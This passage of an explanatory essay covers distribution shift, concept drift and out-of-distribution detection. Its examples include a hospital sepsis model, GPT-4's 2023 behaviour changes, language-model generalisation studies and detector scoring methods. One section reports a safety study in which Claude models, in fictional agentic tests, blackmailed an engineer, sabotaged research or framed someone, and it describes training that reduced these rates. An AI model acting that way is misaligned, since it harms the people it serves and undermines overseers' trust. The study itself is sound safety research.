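The model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, when a warning was of little use. Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The same weakness could have existed at the original three health systems when Epic finished the model, and a test that counted late predictions would have hidden it. Some of what looks like a failure to transfer may therefore be a weakness the model had everywhere.

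### The same model when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the Michigan hospital switched off the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

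Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, which accounts for part of the increase. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to 14%. That would explain a little under half of the rise from 9% to 21%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from additional patients with high scores.

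It is unclear whether these alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious, and one of the letter's authors chairs the hospital committee that stopped using the model. But the letter gives no error rates, and the study of 24 hospitals didn't measure accuracy. Viruses as well as bacteria can cause sepsis, so an alert for someone dying of COVID-19 could be correct. It might still be unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The surge shows that the model's outputs changed abruptly, which is weaker evidence of failure than a measured fall in accuracy.

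Finlayson and colleagues describe the cause in two ways. They mention changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which would be a change in the inputs, and they write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a change in the answers. Both can be true. Suppose that before the pandemic, 30 of 100 patients with a high fever and rapid breathing had bacterial sepsis. Then 200 patients with COVID-19 arrive with the same readings, and none of them has bacterial sepsis. Now only 30 of 300 such patients have it, so the right probability for those readings has dropped from 30% to 10%.

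Whether COVID-19 brought unfamiliar inputs or changed the answers to familiar ones depends on what the patient's record contains. A doctor would see a disease that didn't exist when Epic collected its data, but the model receives only a record, and one showing a high fever and rapid breathing is familiar. If the hospital had added the result of a COVID-19 test to the model's inputs, a positive result would have been out-of-distribution. Without that result, the new disease is a case of concept drift.

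### What happened to the model afterwards

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model that each health system can train on its own past patients. In the 2026 test at four health systems, which covered 227,091 encounters, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. It still produced many false alarms. When hospitals set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

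The score that triggered an alert ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but at none of the other three health systems. The same score can therefore mean very different things in different places, even after local training.

The test can't show whether local training solved the problem of unfamiliar hospitals, because all four health systems used local training, and Epic changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with the method at the same time. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

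In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked a locally trained copy of the new version for drift at hospitals in Massachusetts. They found none between March and August 2024, though five and a half months is a short time. But the AUC for the same patients was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range of 0.09 is twice what the Boston network without diagnosis codes lost in a decade. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a study could easily record a large decline or improvement while the patients and the model's scores stayed the same.

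### Measuring how much each cause contributes

An unfamiliar input and a changed answer differ in kind, because the correct answer can change while the inputs stay the same. The other differences are matters of degree. An input can be more or less improbable under the training distribution, the world can change in a week or over a decade, and a model can already be years out of date when a hospital installs it. When a real system fails, it is therefore often more useful to estimate how much each cause contributed than to pick a single name for the failure.

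*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this with another model at the University of Michigan, which predicts whether patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. On records from 2019–2020, the model had an AUC of 0.778. When the researchers ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021, the AUC was 0.767, a difference small enough to be chance. But the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, got clearly worse, rising from 0.163 to 0.189.

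Drift was the obvious explanation, because a year had passed and a pandemic had begun, but the data also came from different sources. The earlier test used a research database that staff had filled and tidied up after the fact, while the live model used whatever was available at the time. For example, if a nurse measures a patient's temperature at eight in the morning but enters it at noon, the database may show it at eight, although the live model couldn't have used it until noon.

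To separate the two effects, the researchers waited and then extracted the 2020–2021 patients from the research database as well. If A is the model's performance on the 2019–2020 database records, B its performance on the 2020–2021 database records and C its live performance in 2020–2021, then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

A − B reflects the effect of time, because both use the same data source, and B − C reflects the effect of the data source, because both cover the same period. Most of the loss came from the data source. This problem had existed since the first day of live use and didn't depend on unusual patients or changes in the world. If the hospital had assumed the model was out of date and retrained it on newer records from the same database, the mismatch with the live data would have remained.

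## How do the two failures appear in language models?

The researchers who tested the Boston sepsis network knew that its training records contained none of the new diagnosis codes. Outsiders rarely know this much about the training data of a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from much of the text on the internet, and their makers seldom let anyone inspect the training data. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a question is out-of-distribution, and a good answer may only mean that the training data contained something very similar.

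Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across an enormous range of documents. Developers then train it on a smaller set of examples and rewards so that it holds conversations, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An input can resemble much of the pretraining text but be unlike anything in this later training.

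### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

Taken literally, the definition used so far would make nearly every question out-of-distribution. If there were only 20 equally likely choices for each next word, a particular 30-word question would have a probability of about 1 in 10³⁹. Most long questions don't appear word for word in the training data, but models still answer them, so a useful definition has to specify which aspect of the question is new.

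An input's content can be unfamiliar to a model. Tamang and colleagues note that performance can drop abruptly when the input is in a different language or contains very specialised jargon. Which content is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model only on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and then introduced typing errors. A misspelt word is out-of-distribution for that model, but hardly for one trained on internet forums. The paper used a small model because true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with massive pretraining.

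A question could also combine familiar parts in a new way. A model's training data might include plenty of Welsh prose and plenty of chess problems, but no chess problems in Welsh.

Finally, the task could be unlike those in later training. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a language model's distribution includes the text, but also the goals, the form of the interaction and even the scoring rule. For example, a model trained to behave well in conversations might be put in charge of an email account. The text it receives there could all be ordinary, even though its safety training didn't cover managing an account.

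### Letter puzzles with known training data

Researchers can control which inputs are unfamiliar to a model if they build the training data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models from scratch on puzzles that apply two operations in a row to a short string of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABLE becomes NOYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABLE becomes BLEA.

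The models got every step and every answer right on the kinds of puzzle used in training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four pairs of operations and tested them on the missing pair, such as moving the first letter to the end twice. These models had practised both operations, but they got the whole solution right in only 0.01% of cases. They never got it right when an operation was missing from training.

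The models' errors show what they had learned. In the test on a missing pair, the written reasoning was right every time but the final answer was almost always wrong. In another test, the researchers trained models to shift each letter along the alphabet and then move the first letter to the end, and then asked for the opposite order. The models kept to the order they had practised, so all their reasoning was wrong, but all their answers were right because both orders turn ABLE into OYRN.

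Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. But the models quickly learned an unseen kind of puzzle when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

Zhao and colleagues got similar results from models with 62,000 to 3 billion adjustable weights. They also gave two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, further training on the puzzles. Both models had answered at random before this training, which suggests the puzzles were new to them. Afterwards, they showed the same trends. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance from the training data matters, rather than the model's size or design.

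This goes further than the evidence. With two operations and four possible pairs, the training data do little to make a model learn a general rule for combining operations. A large model's pretraining data contain a vast number of operations in many combinations. Training such a model further on the same narrow puzzles mostly tests what it learns from them. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial setting can't capture the variety of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

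They also prove a theorem, but it doesn't settle the matter. It limits the expected loss on new data to roughly

training loss + 2B · Δ,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. (A further term shrinks as the training data grow.) Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which no loss can exceed anyway. The theorem therefore guarantees success close to the training data, but doesn't predict failure far from it.

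### Unsolved problems and easy questions

Language models can solve some problems that have no published solution to copy, so novelty alone doesn't explain their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions by an internal model to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade, and OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

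OpenAI gave such a figure in October, when it published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, which is progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors.

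These solutions show that a language model can do more than repeat answers from its training data, but not that unfamiliarity is harmless. An open problem has familiar definitions, and its solution may combine known methods in a new way. Even so, the models trained on letter puzzles failed on this kind of novelty. Failures on the other 91% of problems provide little evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity, because human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either, and a model could fail on them because they are hard rather than unfamiliar.

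*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill.

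The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With several tries, each could answer at least one question in every group. But when a model had to answer each of the four questions in a group correctly four times, the five models succeeded on only 86% of the groups on average.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a single wrong answer out of sixteen fails the whole group. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the groups. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, most of which it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

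It isn't clear how many of these mistakes come from unfamiliarity. A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail the whole group, but among the twelve best models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one question. Different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three questions caused few mistakes. Something about that variant made it hard, but nobody can check whether similar pictures were rare in the training data.

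The clearest sign of a pull towards the training data is that 8% of the wrong answers dealt with a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. By contrast, 73% were mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. (These shares are approximate, because an AI model sorted the mistakes.)

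How ordinary a question seems to people is a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on (a correlation of −0.64). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was one of the hardest types for models, though one of the easiest for people.

The scores also don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the exam deliberately concentrates on weak points. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 tested models weren't in that panel because they came out after the questions were written, but the tested models' answers later helped the researchers decide which questions to remove. We also can't compare the 86% with human performance. Individual people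 got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

### Safety training that didn't carry over

A model's behaviour can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that place Anthropic's model Claude in fictional scenarios, where it acts as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal. In each test, Claude can advance its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

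Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the misconduct. In their view, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on patterns from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous AI. This resembles the classifiers that moved towards a default answer on strange images, although here the default is a way of continuing a story.

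Researchers tested this account by training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material was designed to target the tests.

The researchers also tried training on situations like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced this only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and enlarging that set to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. However, training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour, so the test results alone overstated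 the improvement.

Data less similar to the tests worked better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no temptation to resist and no tools to use. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test scores as much as training on the 85 million tokens of situations similar to the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

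Whether good behaviour carries over from training to a test depends both on how close the training examples are to the test and on whether they teach something that applies in both places. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on older and mid-sized models. Claude models from Opus 4.5 on had better safety training, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of misconduct, but the researchers say they can't rule out misconduct in untested situations.

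### Knowledge that stops at a date

Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that the models in their experiments hadn't seen the tests in pretraining, because pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the tests. A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its pretraining data end. Anything first published after that date is new to the model unless it is included in later training or the user's question.

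As time passes, a model with a fixed cut-off can fail in both ways. A question about a traffic-zone sign introduced after the cut-off has unfamiliar content. After a town cuts its speed limit, people still ask about the limit in the same words, but "50" is now the wrong answer. This is concept drift, and it lowers the model's accuracy as more laws, prices and office-holders change. Words can also change meaning. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A model that learned the old meaning would misjudge a favourable review that used the word.

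A language model has an advantage over the sign reader because a user can paste the new traffic law into the question. The model may then give the right limit even though its weights haven't changed. Other facts never go out of date, such as 17,077 being prime.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had got worse, and the dispute centred on prime numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions that OpenAI offered in March and June of that year. They first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June version did far worse.

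A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". The reply added a test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. On this view, both versions were guessing, and only their usual guess had changed.

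In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published revised results for 500 primes and 500 composites:

| Numbers that GPT-4 classified correctly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version now looks much better than guessing, since it recognised 70% of the composites. The choice of numbers probably explains this. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even, which makes them easy to spot. The reply, by contrast, had left out any number with a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

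The form of the answers had also changed. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters. The June version wrote about four, enough for little more than "no". Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference to the June version's.

The coding results fit the idea of changed behaviour better. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The newer version was better at programming but worse at following the instruction to provide only code.

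The reply explains such cases by distinguishing a model's abilities, which come mainly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which later training can change easily and often. A model may still have an ability that a particular prompt no longer brings out. The code results support this, but the prime number results are weaker evidence, because probably neither version could reliably test whether a number is prime. Some other changes may have been deliberate, such as the drop in the share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly, from 21% in March to 5% in June.

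A change in a model's behaviour can break a company's software even if the model's abilities are unchanged. The reply acknowledges this, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes a computer scientist whose applications depended on behaviour that changed without notice. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but complained that OpenAI published no release notes to show developers what it had changed.

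### Why a replaced model is neither kind of failure

Chen and colleagues call these changes "drift", but they aren't model drift in the sense used here, because OpenAI had changed the model. If a provider replaces model f with model g while the questions and correct answers stay the same, the expected error changes by

R(g) − R(f) = Σ P(x, y) · [L(g(x), y) − L(f(x), y)].

Here P stays the same and the function changes, which is the reverse of model drift. The prime number questions were no more unusual in June than in March, and their answers hadn't changed, so neither unfamiliar inputs nor a changing world can explain the drop.

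Users can easily mistake a replacement for drift, because they send the same prompt to a service with the same name and get worse results. The two can also happen together. If R₀ is the expected error at the start and R_t the expected error later, then

R_t(g) − R₀(f) = [R_t(g) − R_t(f)] + [R_t(f) − R₀(f)].

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the model, and the second is the drift that would have occurred anyway with the old model. A replacement may reverse some drift, since a newer model often has a later knowledge cut-off, but it may also break prompts that users had tuned to the old one. If those prompts are unlike anything in the new model's later training, the replacement has turned familiar inputs into unfamiliar ones.

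Separating the two brackets requires access to the old model. In 2023, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months, according to the reply to Chen and colleagues. In 2026, Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. They had used it to help select their questions, but by the time they tested the models, Google was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

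## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input before acting on it?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A self-driving car could then slow down, and a hospital system could pass the scan to a doctor. Many detectors work with an already trained classifier, so they are easy to add. They catch some unfamiliar inputs but miss many others, and when unfamiliar inputs are rare, nearly all the alarms are false.

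### Three ways to score an input

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe detection as a statistical test on a single input x. The starting hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution. The detector computes a number s(x) and rejects the hypothesis if

s(x) > τ,

where τ is the threshold. Engineers usually choose τ using familiar data alone, for example so that 95% of held-out road signs score below it.

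Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the classifier's own confidence, which is its maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_k p_k.

A low MSP counts as strange, so we can take s(x) = 1 − MSP(x).

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this discards useful information, because the scores themselves tend to be higher for familiar inputs. Their energy score keeps it:

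E(x) = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)),

where f_k is the score of class k and a high energy counts as strange. If two classes score 10 and 5, the confidence is 99.3% and the energy is about −10. If they score 5 and 0, the confidence is still 99.3%, but the energy rises to about −5. In a real case, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident about one of its own photographs (1.0) and a house number (0.99), while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

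The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the network's internal features instead. If z is the list of features for input x, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and S is a table of how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. With one feature, the distance is ((z − μ)/σ)², so a value 2 units from the average gives a distance of 4 if the standard deviation σ is 1, and 400 if σ is 0.1.

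### Grading a detector

Researchers mostly report the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the medical studies. Here it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, so a detector can have a good AUROC even if the confidence values it uses are absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 91% confident on average about random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the AUROC was 0.90.

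A working detector also needs a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A perfect detector has an FPR@95 of 0%, and one that guesses has 95%. When a confidence cut-off for CIFAR-10 photographs let through 78% of house numbers in the experiments by Hein and colleagues, that was an FPR@95 of 78%. (Some papers use the same name for the reverse. Zhang and colleagues report the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD ones.)

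The two measures can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, switching from MSP to energy improved the FPR@95 from 48% to 36% but slightly worsened the AUROC, from 0.919 to 0.910.

### A dog among cats and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas of this kind can't fix the underlying problem. MSP and energy measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features look. Neither directly measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution, and training a classifier doesn't require it to learn the difference.

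In one experiment, a network that classified photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was shown dogs. A network can separate cats from trucks using features that dogs also have, such as fur. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', so the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes, was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for actual trucks.

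Few real classifiers have only three classes, but the problem also appeared in 14 larger models that classify ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues tested them on three collections of unfamiliar images: one of textures, one of plants and animals from the iNaturalist website, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside the ImageNet classes. The average FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for energy and two similar scores.

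Such a detector can also flag familiar images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the model's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues tested how well only these photographs could be told apart from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was around 0.6. Pictures of stripes led to the opposite mistake, because the models labelled them about as confidently as familiar images.

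The features may contain the necessary information, but the formulas may not use it. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They gave it examples of both kinds, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model in the comparison, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse. The researchers call the classifier's remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

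Detection is difficult partly because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of unfamiliar input. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

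### Showing the model some outliers

If a classifier has no reason to learn what lies outside its classes, engineers can try to give it one. In outlier exposure, they add a collection of unrelated images to the training and penalise the network for confidence about them:

loss = (average loss on familiar examples) + α · (average loss on outliers).

The target for every outlier is an equal probability for each class, and α sets how much the outliers matter.

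Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs, can work very well. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six collections of unfamiliar images. They measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a detector that used the classifier's highest softmax probability (MSP), outlier exposure with a huge collection of small web images reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 8.5%. A version that directly trains the energy score, which combines all the classifier's outputs, reduced it to 3.3%.

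However, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier training helped mainly when the unfamiliar test images resembled those used in training. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, it improved OOD detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also worsened OOD generalisation, reducing accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of unusual images can also give them for a blurred image of a cat.

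Engineers could instead add an extra class for "anything else", but this has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Ensembles and models of the data

Another idea is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This seems promising because networks that differ only in their random seed disagree more on unusual photographs. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network is right, given limited training data, and Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty disappears as the data grow. With unlimited photographs of cats and trucks, every network might agree that a dog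 is a cat, although dogs would still be unfamiliar.

One test used a statistical method that represents many possible versions of a network's final layer. As the training data increased, the versions became more alike and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse. This is indirect evidence about full ensembles, whose members can differ in every layer.

A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of the input itself. This seems to make it better suited to the task, but a more accurate estimate of p(x) doesn't always make a better detector. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct centre, 0, gives −2 and +2 the same probability, although +2 is much more likely to be an unfamiliar input. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong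 model, with its centre far below 0, gives larger numbers lower probabilities throughout this range, and its AUROC is 0.92.

Whether an input x should count as unfamiliar depends on how probable it is under the unfamiliar distribution compared with the familiar one, and p(x) gives only the familiar probability. Estimating the other requires some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Without one, results vary from case to case. For example, a modern image generator was reasonably good at detecting the iNaturalist pictures but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

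### Distant inputs and broad training

Detectors work better on inputs that are very different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on unfamiliar images, which they divided into near and far by how much they differed from the training data. For an ImageNet classifier, MSP had an AUROC of 0.760 on near images and 0.852 on far ones. The best method on far images reached 0.957. It removes part of the network's internal signal before computing a score.

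This comparison is partly circular, because for ImageNet the researchers classified collections as near or far by how well detectors did on them. For smaller datasets, they grouped the images by content, and the pattern was less consistent. MSP did better on far images than on near ones with CIFAR-10 (0.907 versus 0.880) but worse with CIFAR-100 (0.778 versus 0.803).

An input that looks more unusual to people can also be harder for a detector to flag. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on pictures of skin with ink marks, using a classifier that identifies reddish lesions. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though black ink looks less like a lesion. Most of the 40 methods they tested got significantly worse when the unusual object didn't resemble what the classifier is meant to identify.

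Training on a wider range of images helps more reliably, as Li and colleagues accept. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of MSP was 83% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, trained on a vast collection of internet images. Broad training gives a network more features, including some that separate dogs from cats even if the final task doesn't require it.

It also makes the test harder to interpret, because the "strange" images may have been in the training data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues saw AUROC rise sharply for networks trained on that collection. A leak can instead lower AUROC if it puts the supposedly unknown class among the detector's examples of familiar data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 in a test on documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to this mistake.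 A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that the usual way of building benchmarks causes the same problem.

A detector that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 kinds of image and found that their rankings didn't carry over from one kind to another. The Mahalanobis score had the best average but failed badly on ImageNet. One image labelled as far from ImageNet in a popular benchmark was a copy of an ImageNet picture.

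Detectors also flag images that the model should be able to handle. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the familiar images, MSP's AUROC on near images fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

### Five thousand false alarms

None of these measures accounts for how often OOD inputs occur. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 road signs are OOD, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar signs and misses 60% of OOD ones. This detector performs slightly better than the 14 ImageNet models did on average.

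| | OOD signs | Familiar signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 4,995 | 5,035 |
| No alarm | 60 | 94,905 | 94,965 |

Only 40 of the 5,035 alarms are correct, or about one in 126. A car that reads a thousand signs a day would raise about 50 false alarms daily and catch two OOD signs every five days. If the car braked at every alarm, the detector might well cause more accidents than it prevented.

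In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and a is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm, then

share of alarms that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

Catching more OOD signs hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught every OOD sign (r = 1), only 100 of 5,095 alarms would be correct, or about 2%. Reducing the false-alarm rate *a* helps much more, but the stricter threshold also lets more OOD signs through. If engineers allowed only 100 false alarms, the detector would catch at most 40 OOD signs, and probably far fewer, so at least 71% of its alarms would still be false.

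The same detector is much more useful where unfamiliar inputs are common. If 10% of signs were OOD, perhaps because the car had moved to another country, the detector would catch 4,000 of them and raise 4,500 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both places. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is a poor guide when one group is far larger than the other.

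### Predicting errors instead of strangeness

An alarm about a familiar sign isn't necessarily wasted, because the model may be about to misread it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor, a program that checks a model while it runs, should catch the model's errors rather than strange inputs. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

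scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}.

Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting inputs outside a model's scope, which is the set of inputs the model predicts correctly. Unlike the boundary of a training distribution, the scope has an exact definition, and researchers can measure it on any labelled test set. It is specific to one model, so retraining changes it.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with preventing errors without losing correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images as out-of-distribution would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

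They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using labels that showed which images were unfamiliar. They ran 54 tests across two networks. Each test mixed ordinary test images with a collection of images from new classes, altered images or adversarial images. In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and adversarial images.

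The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on the mixture of images, and it could be far higher in everyday use. In the earlier example of a sign reader at launch, only 2% of the errors were on unfamiliar signs, so even a perfect OOD detector would miss the other 98%.

This partly answers the objection by Li and colleagues. MSP measures how unsure the model is between known labels, which makes it the wrong measure for finding OOD inputs but a sensible one for predicting errors. If a smudged sign could be a 30 or an 80, an alarm is useful even though the sign is familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. It still misses errors the network makes confidently, such as calling a dog a truck.

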